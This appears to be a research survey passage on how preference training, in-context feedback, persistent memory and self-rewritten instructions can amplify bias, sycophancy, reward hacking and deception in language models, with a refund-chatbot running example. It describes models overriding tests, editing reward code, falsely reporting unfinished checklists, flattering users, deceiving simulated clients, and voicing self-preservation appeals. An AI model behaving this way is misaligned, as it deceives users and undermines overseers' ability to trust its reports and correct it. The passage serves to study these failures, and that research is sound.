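Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, built a model with this kind of correlation to see how RLHF would affect the model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, to give two kinds of reply to prompts containing the words "can you". About half of these replies were accurate and safe but kept mentioning "AI", whatever the subject. The others didn't mention "AI" and told the user to do something harmful. The mentions of "AI" stood in for any bias that labellers have no reason to reward.

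The model then wrote four replies to each of 5,120 prompts. GPT-4.1 ranked them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers paired the best reply to each prompt with the worst. Only the better reply contained the keyword in 41.21% of the pairs, and only the worse reply did in 0.12%. In most of the other pairs, neither did. GPT-4.1 did not favor the keyword itself. When two replies had similar content, it chose the one without the keyword 79.4% of the time.

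Human labellers showed the same pattern. Twenty people recruited online chose the best and worst replies to 993 prompts. They preferred a reply with the keyword to one without it in 36.05% of cases and made the opposite choice in 1.31%.

The reward model trained on GPT-4.1's rankings came to favour the keyword. In 1,000 new pairs with otherwise similar content, it scored the version with "AI" higher 76.9% of the time. Hahm and colleagues then optimised the model's replies in three ways.

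| Method | How it uses the preferences | Replies with the keyword |
|---|---|---|
| Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) | Reinforcement learning with the reward model's scores | 19.4% → 100% |
| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | Changes the weights directly from the pairs | 19.4% → 100% |
| Best-of-16 sampling | Picks the highest-scoring of 16 drafts | 20% → 60% |

DPO shows that the problem can arise without a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for the best policy gives r = β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z(x). Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry loss cancels Z(x), because both replies answer the same prompt, and leaves a loss that contains only the policy. Ambiguity in the labels therefore passes directly to the policy.

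GPT-4.1's quality scores for the replies also rose as the keyword spread, so a developer who tracked only quality would have thought the training was going well. The penalty for straying from the starting model did little to hold the keyword back in PPO, because the researchers set its weight, β, to just 0.001. With that weight, the formula for the best policy implies that even a 0.01-point advantage in reward would multiply the odds of a reply by about 22,000. A stronger penalty would probably have stopped the rise earlier.

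### Which link in the chain matters

Hahm and colleagues changed one part of the set-up at a time to find the cause, and found that the trigger phrase was unnecessary. When they trained a model to link quality with the keyword on all prompts, best-of-16 sampling raised the keyword's share from 45.4% to 97.2%.

The increase depended on the correlation with quality. In a version where replies with the keyword were only slightly better, their share still rose from 11.0% to 33.2%. When both kinds of reply were about equally good, the share didn't rise. A small advantage can be enough because a label doesn't record the margin, so a narrow win counts as much as an easy one.

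Using an independent reward model didn't solve the problem either. The researchers tried four public ones, and all of them preferred the reply without the keyword when the content was otherwise similar. Best-of-N sampling with these models still made the keyword more common, because the replies that contained it were better than the alternatives the model had written. In the refund case, a judge who disliked the six-week line might still choose a reply containing it over an honest one that insulted the customer.

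The bias could also pass to other models through the preference data. Hahm and colleagues took two models in which the keyword had no link with quality and trained them with reward models built from the biased pairs. The keyword's share rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in Qwen3-4B and from 11.0% to 15.0% in Llama-3.2-3B, much smaller increases than in the original model. When they mixed biased pairs into an ordinary preference dataset, at 5% of the data, best-of-N sampling amplified the keyword about as much as it had with the original biased dataset. A company that reuses preference data from another model could therefore pass that model's biases to its own.

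A reward model's distortion can also spread to topics its training data never covered. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) trained reward models to prefer harmful advice in areas such as medicine, finance and home safety. The preference carried over to open-ended general questions, while training on a harmless preference had no such effect. Language models trained on the same data showed a much weaker preference for harmful replies than the reward models.

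### Brands, propaganda and self-preservation

A habit of mentioning AI is harmless, so Hahm and colleagues repeated the experiment with nine other biases:

- propaganda for sexism, populism or militarism;
- promotion of Tesla, Coca-Cola or Nike;
- "instrumental goals", meaning aims that help a system achieve many other aims: self-preservation, resource acquisition and cognitive enhancement.

All nine biases became more common under best-of-N sampling, the only method the researchers used for them. The self-preservation replies stressed how useful the model was and what people would lose by turning it off. A reply with such language beat one without it in 31.76% of pairs, while the reverse happened in 0.06%.

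Two of the names sound more alarming than the behaviours they describe. "Resource acquisition" meant asking the user for more information, data or other resources to improve the conversation, and "cognitive enhancement" meant asking for feedback or asking about the user's approach to a problem. A good tutor might do both. Self-preservation comes closer to influence-seeking, but the experiment measured only what the model wrote, and the model had no opportunity to prevent its own shutdown.

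### Detecting and removing the bias

Hahm and colleagues' detection method relies on the fact that the language model wrote two distinct kinds of reply. For each of 200 prompts, they sampled 512 replies and recorded the model's internal activity at the end of each one. They used half of the replies to find the direction in this activity that best separated high-scoring from low-scoring replies, then checked whether the other half formed two clusters along that direction.

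The method flagged 50 prompts for the biased model and only two for an ordinary one. "Can you" was the most common two-word phrase in the flagged prompts, so the method could help a developer find a hidden trigger. But 56% of the flagged prompts didn't contain the trigger, and the method missed 44% of the prompts that did. Hahm and colleagues think it may also react to differences in quality among unbiased replies.

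Removing the bias was harder. The researchers first tried repeated RLHF, in which the best model from each round supplies new preference data for the next reward model. The keyword still spread quickly in the first three rounds. By the fifth, its growth had slowed sharply because both replies contained it in 64.52% of the pairs, so the labels for those pairs carried no information about it. But quality also improved more slowly.

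They also tested three kinds of reward model designed to resist reward hacking. InfoRM is meant to discard information irrelevant to people's preferences, WARM averages the weights of several reward models, and RRM adds training pairs in which the losing reply comes from a different prompt. The table shows the results with PPO. The win rate is how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's replies to the starting model's, with ties counted as half a win.

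| Reward model | Highest share with the keyword | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| WARM | 100% | above 90% |
| RRM | 67% | 70% |
| InfoRM | 59% | 64% |

A method that keeps predictive information would tend to keep the keyword, because the keyword did help to predict the labels. Averaging several reward models doesn't help much if they have all learned the same bias.

The trade-off between bias and quality partly reflects how the researchers built the model. Its replies without the keyword were mostly harmful, so avoiding the keyword initially meant giving worse answers. A chatbot that can already write good, honest refund replies might face a smaller trade-off. Developers could also add training pairs that break the correlation between bias and quality, such as a pair that ranks a clear, honest reply above a clear, misleading one. But they would need to know which bias to look for.

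### From flattery to editing the reward code

A model can influence its training more directly by changing the code that calculates its reward. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison and colleagues, 2024) studied whether milder forms of gaming could lead to this, using a planned series of tasks that ran from flattery to editing reward code. Hahm and colleagues summarise its result as showing that language models can manipulate files that define their reward function, although training didn't use those files. An edit therefore showed what the model would do but couldn't reinforce that behaviour. The researchers also designed the progression from one kind of gaming to the next, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary training would lead a model to edit its reward code.

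In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied a case in which tampering earned reward during training. The model had to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The problem was in one file and the test for the answer was in another, and the model could edit both. It could earn the reward by solving the problem, changing the problem to an easier one, or rewriting the test so that it always passed.

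Only two of eight small models learned to cheat when reinforcement learning was their only training on the task. The researchers then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, selected because they passed the test. Fewer than 200 of these (1.2%) had passed by cheating, though nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat. After this fine-tuning, reinforcement learning made cheating common in several models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on 96% of problems, nearly always by overriding the test, while Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated at all. When the researchers removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning, Qwen's cheating stayed near zero.

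The habit also carried over to HumanEval, an unrelated set of programming problems. Among Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that an automatic monitor classed as cheating rose from 3% to 38%. The model copied expected answers into its code instead of overriding the test. It had therefore learned more than one specific trick, but it moved from a more drastic form of cheating to a milder one, the opposite of the escalation that Denison and colleagues studied.

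Models that are similarly able to find loopholes can also differ in how often they use them. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports tests on 13 types of exploit that were absent from the training data. After fine-tuning on examples of other exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the new ones when asked to look for them. Without that request, GPT-OSS used exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen in less than 5%.

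In some experiments, cheating on code has led to other kinds of harmful behaviour. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, and its instructions included hints about how to get round the tests. As the model learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in unrelated scenarios. In one, it is a trading assistant at a firm that will expand its AI trading programme if one more human manager is found to have broken securities rules. The model can frame a colleague by inventing a violation. The researchers averaged this scenario with a blackmail scenario and several measures from automated audits, so their overall score doesn't measure influence-seeking alone.

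Models trained on a version of the problems without the loopholes showed no such increase. The behaviour also didn't spread much when the training instructions described cheating as acceptable, although the models still cheated. Jose and Stastny suggest that pretraining links cheating with other bad behaviour, so that reinforcing one strengthens the other. They tested a similar mechanism by fine-tuning a model on invented documents that linked reward hacking with consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results. After this model learned to cheat, it gave more consequentialist answers to moral questions, while a model that learned to cheat without fine-tuning on the documents did not.

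Mild gaming does not always lead to more serious misconduct. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of reward hacking, and the model still scored 0% on the paper's main measure of misalignment, although an internal feature associated with a toxic persona became more active. The result depends on the model, how it learned to cheat and what its earlier training associated with cheating.

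### Whether the correlation arises on its own

Hahm and colleagues chose a bias and taught their model to put it in its better replies. The model didn't need to know that those replies would become training data. The researchers leave open whether ordinary training produces such a correlation between bias and quality. Neither their experiment nor the curriculum that runs from flattery to reward code shows a model planning to shape its own training, though the word "tampering" may suggest it.

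Rewards do sometimes correlate with other traits unintentionally, though. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports that the longer reply is preferred 56% to 63% of the time in open preference datasets, and that reward models turn this mild imbalance into a strong preference for length.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general condition for such a trait to spread. Let g equal 1 if a reply has the trait and 0 if it doesn't. For a given prompt, the best policy changes the trait's share by

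Cov(g, e^(r/β)) / Z(x)

where the covariance is taken over the starting model's replies. The trait spreads if replies that have it also have a higher average value of e^(r/β), whether or not anyone meant to reward it. At low β, a few replies with very high scores can decide the outcome.

A trait that wins most comparisons won't necessarily get a higher average score. Suppose labellers prefer an agreeing reply to each of nine corrections 60% of the time, but prefer a tenth correction to it 99% of the time. If the reward model fits these preferences exactly, the agreeing reply's score minus each correction's score equals the log-odds that labellers prefer the agreeing reply. This gap is 0.41 for each of the nine corrections and −4.60 for the tenth. The average gap is about −0.09, so the corrections score slightly higher on average.

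Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on prompts in which the user suggested a wrong answer or wrongly challenged a correct one. They generated 64 replies that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. For roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies got the higher average score. Best-of-N sampling then increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the others. The correlation between agreement and reward, which the researchers hadn't created, thus predicted whether agreement would rise or fall.

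They suggest that the problem may be worse if the person who asks the question also rates the answers, because that person may share the mistake. They didn't test this, but it would apply to any company that trains models on its customers' ratings.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an unplanned correlation between a reward and a word in commercial training. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared in ChatGPT's replies 175% more often. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, this reward tended to score replies with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other replies to the same problem. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins.

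During training, the habit also spread to replies without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI later found many examples containing these words in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which training rewards a quirk, the model produces it more often, and some of that output becomes data for further training. Hahm and colleagues studied a similar process, although here the reward itself favoured the words. OpenAI doesn't separate the effect of reusing the data from other ways the habit could have spread. The goblins were harmless and easy to notice, but a slight tendency to discourage refunds might not be.

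To find out whether the same thing happens with manipulation, researchers could examine an ordinary model's replies before preference training. They would check whether labellers more often prefer replies with traits they had no instructions to reward, such as discouraging refunds or urging the user to keep relying on the model. If that preference disappeared when the replies were of equal quality, the trait would be rewarded because it correlates with quality, as the keyword was. The researchers could then train one copy of the model on the original pairs and another on pairs edited to break the correlation. If the trait became more common only in the first copy, a correlation that nobody had deliberately introduced would have shaped the training.

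Showing that a model had planned this would take different evidence. OpenAI gives an example in which researchers lead a model to believe that its grader rewards a particular style of code. If the model adopts the style, it may be trying to satisfy the grader, but it may also have inferred that users want the style, or training may have made the style more prominent. Researchers could adapt the test that Højmark and colleagues used on o3 by giving two copies of a model the same information about what users want but opposite beliefs about whether their replies will become training data. Planning would become a more plausible explanation if the model put the unwanted trait into its best replies only when it believed its replies would become training data.

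## Experiments without retraining: learning within a conversation and through memory

A model can also improve a tactic while its weights stay fixed. Suppose it tells the headphone customer that the crackle wears off and that refunds take six weeks. She replies that six weeks is very long, but the crackle is driving her mad. The model gave its first reply with probability π(y₁ | x), and it gives the next with probability π(y₂ | x, y₁, o₁), where o₁ is her answer. The rule π hasn't changed, but its input now includes an attempt and its outcome. The model may therefore drop the claim about the crackle and emphasize the six-week wait.

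A model does not necessarily learn from success or failure within a conversation. Reinforcement learning directly makes high-scoring replies more likely, but within a conversation the model has to infer from the text whether an attempt went well, and its earlier training must have made it inclined to adjust. Researchers call it in-context reward hacking when such adjustments raise a score while the quality the score is supposed to measure stalls or gets worse.

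### Rewriting for a score

*Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Alexander Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) studied this kind of loop by having a model repeatedly rewrite tweets to get more engagement from simulated people. A different team, Pan, He and colleagues, report in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) that this optimisation also made the tweets more toxic. The toxicity was a side effect, since the model was only trying to raise engagement. The experiment concerns influence on an audience, but a nasty post can attract attention without deceiving anyone.

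The essay experiment by Pan and colleagues concerns only a score. One copy of GPT-3.5 edited college application essays, and another copy graded them from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements. After five rounds of editing, people with a background in the humanities graded the essays using the same criteria. The model's grades rose well above theirs and stayed high in the last round, when the human grades fell. Both sets of grades kept rising only for grammar and punctuation.

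Another copy of GPT-3.5 graded each essay without seeing the earlier rounds, and its grades were close to the human ones. Much of the change therefore seems to have happened in the grader that took part in the exchange, since the essays hadn't become better at fooling GPT-3.5 in general. The gap between that grader's scores and the human ones was also no longer statistically significant when the editor and the grader saw different numbers of earlier rounds. Pan and colleagues suggest that two copies of a model make the same mistakes about what counts as good writing when they see the same text. The headphone customer reads the same conversation as the chatbot, but she isn't a copy of it, so the chatbot can't rely on this effect to win her over. The problem was milder with GPT-4, and the human grades were still rising in the later rounds.

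### Learning to lie about a checklist

McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, gave models a more explicit chance to learn from failure. They reused the tasks from the curriculum that runs from flattery to editing reward code. After each attempt, the model saw its score. If the score was too low, they prompted the model to reflect on how it could do better and then try again. All its earlier attempts and reflections stayed in the conversation.

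In one task, a busy user asks whether the team did everything on a checklist before starting an expensive training run. The model has not finished some of the items it was responsible for. The user says that restarting would be costly and upsetting, and promises to check later that the model didn't lie. An honest answer scores −1, and a false report that the list is complete scores 1.

GPT-4o-mini never gave the false report in 10,240 single attempts, but with reflection it did so in 2% of 512 runs. Having several attempts per run can't explain the difference. The highest single-attempt rate consistent with zero false reports in 10,240 attempts is about 0.03%, and at that rate ten independent attempts would produce the false report in only 0.3% of runs. In the other models tested (GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview), the rate rose with reflection from about 1% or less to as much as 97%. More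 capable models found the tactic more often and after fewer reflections.

The change is clear in one transcript from a copy of GPT-4o-mini that the researchers had already fine-tuned on two milder tasks. The model first reported honestly that the checklist was incomplete. After seeing its low score, it wrote a plan to deceive the user, then claimed on its second attempt that everything was done. Many other transcripts were less coherent. In some, the model tried to help by completing the missing items, although the instructions said it was too late.

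A false report about finished work deceives the user, and two of the other tasks rewarded flattery. In one, the model had to agree with the user's philosophical views, and in the other, it had to give weak poems at least three points out of five because the applicant who wrote them would otherwise be upset. However, the users in these tasks were fixed messages that never replied. The experiment shows that the model can use a numerical score to learn which lies are rewarded, but it doesn't show whether the model can learn what people will believe.

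The tasks also left no honest way to succeed. A truthful model got a low score each time, followed by a request to improve, which is close to marking the truth as the wrong answer. A refund chatbot would get more mixed feedback, because many customers are pleased with an honest answer, such as that their money will arrive in five days.

In the most serious task, the model could edit a mock version of the code that calculated its reward. Reflection alone never led GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini to do this.

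### How a temporary lesson becomes a lasting one

Whatever the model works out during a run is lost when the run ends, unless someone keeps the text. McKee-Reid and colleagues kept the successful attempts and used them as training data:

1. GPT-4o-mini made up to five attempts at a task, with reflection in between.
2. If an attempt passed the score threshold, the researchers added it to a dataset.
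3. They fine-tuned the model on that dataset and moved on to the next task.
4. They then tested the model on tasks it had not trained on, allowing one attempt and no reflection.

Any gaming in these tests had to come from the changed weights. Reflection leads the model to replies it would almost never produce in a single attempt, and training can then reinforce those replies.

In two of three training runs, the final model edited its reward function in a few of its test attempts. The researchers also trained comparison models on successes from single attempts, with the same budget of generated text, and none of these edited the reward function. But two of the three comparison runs ended early because they had produced fewer than ten successful examples of the next task, so part of the benefit of reflection was that it supplied enough examples for training to continue. The experiment shows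 that this route is possible, but the runs were too few and the edits too rare to estimate how likely it is.

A company that trains on successful chats could do the same without meaning to. If its chatbot tries honesty, then sympathy, and finally the six-week line, a new model trained only on the closing messages may open with that line.

### When the feedback is wrong

More recent experiments show that models readily adjust even when they were right to begin with. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 184 programming problems. For each problem, they swapped the expected outputs of two tests, so that a correct program would fail both. After each attempt, the model saw one failed test, which could be genuine or false.

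All six models wrote worse programs after receiving feedback than on their first attempt. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs got worse with each attempt, although they steadily improved when all the tests were correct. GPT-5 tended to alternate between damaging its program to satisfy a false test and repairing it when a genuine one appeared. Models rarely just wrote the expected answer into the code. More often, they reinterpreted the problem and rewrote the program to solve a different one.

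Chen and colleagues call this in-context reward hacking, but the models had no one to manipulate, and "gaming" is too strong a word for much of what they did. A programmer whose code fails a test has good reason to suspect her own mistake. The result is still relevant to chatbots, because an annoyed customer can play the same role as the false test. A chatbot that correctly says a sale item is not refundable may change its answer when the customer gets angry, for the same reason that these models changed their programs.

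Reinforcement learning made the models easier to sway. In Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model, the number of such errors rose from 229 to 855 after training on coding tasks with correct feedback. When the researchers added examples with false feedback to the training data, the number fell to 85. The model also became somewhat slower to accept good advice and did slightly worse on a separate coding benchmark.

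Agents also commonly game scores without any false feedback. An early version of *SpecBench* (2026) examined agents that repeatedly revised code based on test results. The agents raised their test scores without any real improvement in 73.8% of attempts to speed up programs for graphics chips and 46.8% of attempts at a set of algorithm problems.

### Telling a model what it will gain

In these loops, the model sees a score after it acts. A company might instead tell a chatbot in its instructions that customer satisfaction is the main measure of success. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, tested whether such statements affect manipulation. They ran 13,590 scenarios with six models in six settings: bargaining, debate, a shared village fund, sales, a hiring-style committee and sorting an inbox. In each setting, they varied what the instructions permitted,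 how strong the incentive was and how much manipulation would help.

Incentives had a clear effect in only two of the six settings. In bargaining, two agents each stated how much they valued 100 tokens and split them in proportion to those stated values, which rewarded exaggeration. The incentive was a penalty for misstating the value, and at its highest level five of the models almost stopped lying, while Llama 3.3 70B hardly changed. In the committee, the incentive was a competition the agent could win or lose. In the other four settings, the instructions only restated a goal the agent already had, and manipulation changed little on average. Zaman and colleagues conclude that a stated incentive has no effect unless it adds new reward structure.

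Their own figures support a weaker conclusion. They measure each effect as a slope, which is how steeply manipulation changes with the strength of the incentive. In the inbox setting, the assistant had a hidden instruction that discouraged it from passing on messages about a topic such as billing complaints. The average slope for the incentive was 0.079, below the 0.10 limit they had set in advance for "inert". But the slope was 0.203 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.187 for Grok 4, both higher than the committee's average of 0.181. The other four models were below 0.05. They also warn that slopes from different settings aren't directly comparable.

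The study does concern manipulation of others, although the targets were simulated or scripted. It measured how much models manipulated under each condition, but not whether they manipulated more after succeeding. In the sales setting, a scripted buyer asked five factual questions, and how often the model misled the buyer depended mainly on how bad the product was. A company selling faulty headphones might therefore see more deception than one selling good ones, even with the same model and instructions. The company also couldn't rely on a model's record in other settings, because the models' rankings in one setting were almost unrelated to their rankings in another, with an average correlation of 0.055.

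### Persistent memory and stored ratings

A system whose memory persists between conversations can learn from earlier customers without retraining. Shao and colleagues, whose service agent learned to offer refunds without being asked, tested this in two ways.

They first wrote 40 test cases by hand, in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each contained a record of past actions and the feedback they had received, followed by a new request. In over 60% of cases, leading models of 2025, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did what had earned good feedback before, even though it went against the interests of the user or the company. Without the records, no model did so in any case. In one medical case, where calming patients down had earned good feedback, Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured a person with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing.

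Because the researchers wrote these records themselves, the test shows how models respond to a misleading history, but not how often one would build up. In a second test, they let an agent based on Qwen2.5-72B build its own history by handling 100 simulated service conversations and storing the results. After every ten conversations, they gave it ten test requests. Its behaviour was stable for most of the first 60 conversations and then suddenly became much worse. According to the logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund between the 50th and 60th conversations and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as a way to get good ratings.

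This is a single simulation with few test requests, but it suggests an important difference from training. A memory entry can change behaviour at once if the system retrieves it for every similar request, whereas one success in training normally changes a model's weights only a little, and a developer might notice the gradual change.

The over-generous agent gamed its feedback by giving customers what they asked for at the company's expense. It wasn't manipulating the customers, who gave the ratings but didn't bear the cost. The medical case is worse for the user, but there too the agent repeated something that had pleased people, and nothing suggests that it was trying to mislead the patient. The same mechanism could still spread manipulation if the agent stored an avoided refund as a success.

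The average rate of such behaviour fell from 71.8% to 51.4% when the instructions described the memories as references and told the agent to make its own decision.

### Separating feedback from memory

Memory can change a model's behaviour for reasons unrelated to whether its earlier behaviour succeeded. Jain and Park (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real conversations from each of 38 people. Profiles drawn from these conversations made models more likely to agree with their users, by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some models became more agreeable even when the added text was synthetic. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found that models with memory systems were more sycophantic than models that read the full chat history, and that much of the increase came from extracting the memories. Neither study rewarded agreement, so an increase in flattery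 as a chatbot saves more chats isn't by itself evidence that it has learned what works.

Safety can decline in a similar way. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports that agents became more likely to carry out harmful requests after storing experiences from only harmless tasks. The decline began early and didn't reverse on its own.

To isolate learning from success, an experiment has to keep the memory and change only the feedback. Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) came close in *MemEvoBench*. They gave models a memory that mixed correct and misleading entries, then asked three rounds of related questions on subjects such as health, finance and customer service. The system saved each answer before the next round. In one version, it also saved feedback from a simulated user who praised risky shortcuts and complained about safe but inconvenient advice.

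The table shows how often the models gave unsafe answers in the third round, when two rounds of answers were already in memory.

| Model | Answers saved | Answers and feedback saved |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 76.9% | 83.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.0% | 89.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4o | 91.7% | 94.0% |

Feedback raised the rate of unsafe answers for every model in the table, by between two and nine percentage points. The misleading entries had a much larger effect, since these models already gave unsafe answers to 77% to 89% of first-round questions, before any feedback. Feedback also partly undid the benefit of a safeguard, a tool for correcting the model's memory. With this tool, Qwen3-235B gave unsafe answers to 16.7% of third-round questions without feedback and 26.9% with it. The experiment measured bad advice, such as drinking ever more coffee for a headache, and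 most bad advice isn't manipulation. But the feedback made answers that please people in the short term more common, as customer ratings might.

The form of the memory also matters. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered the stored experience of agents built on 13 models to see whether their decisions changed. The agents consistently depended on raw records of past attempts, but often ignored or misread short summaries of the lessons, even when the summaries were the only experience they had. A transcript of a chat in which a customer kept the goods after hearing about the six weeks might therefore have more effect than a note that customers tend to do so.

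AI systems can also pick up a stored tactic that they never tried themselves. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found that some coding agents learned to cheat automated tests from other agents' code and from shared memory. GPT-5.5 almost never copied the cheating from code. The study covers only cheating on tests, and nobody has shown that tactics for manipulating people spread the same way.

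### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

A system can also store what it has learned in its own instructions, which the model reads at the start of every conversation. *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that a lesson stored this way can involve deceiving someone. Agents competed for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. Each agent had a private description of its real abilities, costs and deadlines, while the client, played by GPT-4o, saw only what the agents claimed. After one session, an agent read the record of what both sides had said and how it had done, drew a conclusion and rewrote its instructions, with no change to its weights.

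The researchers permitted some agents to deceive and did not mention deception to others. Even the agents in the second group won more contracts and deceived more often. GPT-5's share of contracts won rose from 6% to 48%, and the share of its turns that contained a deceptive claim rose from 64% to 78%. For Qwen3-Max, the shares rose from 8% to 44% and from 52% to 68%. Gemini 2.5 Pro agents that had reflected without any guidance on honesty explicitly chose to deceive in 80% of the cases examined.

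However, the agents didn't discover deception by succeeding at it. Before any rewriting, each of the six models already made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions when its instructions didn't mention deception. The rise in deception also can't by itself explain the much larger rise in contracts won. Agents that reflected on how to win honestly did well too, and Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract after doing so. All the agents may have gained from seeing what the competitor offered or learning what the client wanted to hear.

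Agents instructed to be honest still made deceptive claims in about 40% of turns. Gemini and Kimi K2 made more than five such claims per session under this instruction, compared with fewer than four for agents that reflected freely. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher count as the extra rhetorical effort that honesty requires, but by their own definition it counts deceptive claims. The instruction seems to have concentrated the deception in fewer turns.

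They also tested whether a strategy learned in one scenario worked in nine others. Gemini and Qwen won all nine with strategies from agents that had reflected on how to deceive, while Qwen's honest strategy won only 67%. Overstating one's abilities works for any contract because, unlike an honest pitch, it doesn't have to fit the bidder's actual strengths. The simulated client never found out whether the work got done and had no memory of who had misled it before, so this advantage might not last with real clients, who do find out after signing.

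People can read lessons written as instructions, which is an advantage over changed weights. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, used a stronger model to improve the instructions given to Qwen3-30B-A3B. The stronger model saw a batch of replies with their scores and proposed new instructions. The program kept the new instructions for further testing if they raised the average score on the same batch.

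One of their tasks was modelled on the earlier experiments with gameable users. A simulated user asks about a delusional idea, for example whether the new streetlights are there to watch her. Summaries of her past chats suggest whether she trusts AI blindly or checks what it tells her. The score rewards agreeing with trusting users and answering sceptical ones sensibly. In one rewarded reply, the model praised the user's intuition and cited an invented study about cameras in streetlights.

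The improved instructions usually described the tactic openly, telling the model to agree with users who seemed trusting. When the researchers trained the same model by reinforcement learning instead, its written reasoning rarely explained why it contradicted some users and not others. Readable instructions also made the behaviour easier to remove: when another model deleted the passages describing the tactic, the behaviour became less common and the answers improved by the standard the researchers actually cared about.

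The stronger models seemed to avoid proposing such tactics, so most of the experiments explicitly asked them to look for ways to exploit the score. The results therefore show that a company could find and delete a manipulative lesson, but not how often an ordinary system would write one. A reviewer who reads the instructions can also miss manipulation. In rare cases, the instructions encouraged the behaviour without describing it. And if a model already misleads people as often as the score rewards, it can score well without any instruction to mislead. A reviewer could then approve a harmless-looking text while the chatbot went on telling customers that refunds take six weeks.

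## Observation of deployed systems

A company reinforces successful tactics most directly when it turns users' reactions into a reward and updates the model's weights. Cursor, which makes a code editor, does this continuously. Meta has tested it on its chatbot, and OpenAI says in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it trains its models partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. Training on users' chats doesn't necessarily teach a model what worked on them. A company might use the chats to show a model how people phrase their questions, or use ratings only to compare two finished models.

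Users' reactions can also matter without serving as a reward. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant, Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reported that the model made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims in difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, so the complaints served as a test of accuracy. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI considered some users' fondness for the warmth of GPT-4o, an older model, when developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Staff can therefore carry a preference from one model to the next even if no algorithm does. Sharma, McCain and colleagues write in *Who's in Charge?* (2026) that human feedback is still central to training chatbots, although developers now often add synthetic data based on a written description of good behaviour.

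### Retraining every few hours

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. The model handles over 400 million requests a day. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain the training with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25 on average, so the best policy shows a suggestion only if p is above 25%.

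The policy gradient needs examples from the model it is updating, so Cursor has to release each new version before it can update the model again. Releasing a version and collecting programmers' reactions takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed for the same amount of use, so the model seems to have learned mainly when not to make a suggestion.

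In March 2026, Cursor described a similar method for Composer, an agent that edits code on request, according to Daily Dose of DS. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they can release a retrained version as often as every five hours. In a live comparison, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

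Composer, which often has to call tools, for example to read a file, also learned to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. The training process originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so a broken call spared Composer a negative score. Jackson and colleagues describe this as deliberate, but the policy gradient can explain it without assuming that Composer planned it. If failures make valid calls less likely, the probabilities of the other options have to rise, including that of a broken call that has never earned a reward. The team fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

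Composer's other habit was to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward penalised writing bad code but not declining to write any. Jackson and colleagues say Composer's rate of editing falls steeply if nobody intervenes. They caught the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward.

In these cases, the behaviour met all four conditions for a tactic to spread: it occurred, improved the score, changed the weights, and carried over to new tasks. But neither habit worked by misleading the programmer. Broken calls exploited a gap in data collection, and a clarifying question is often what a user needs.

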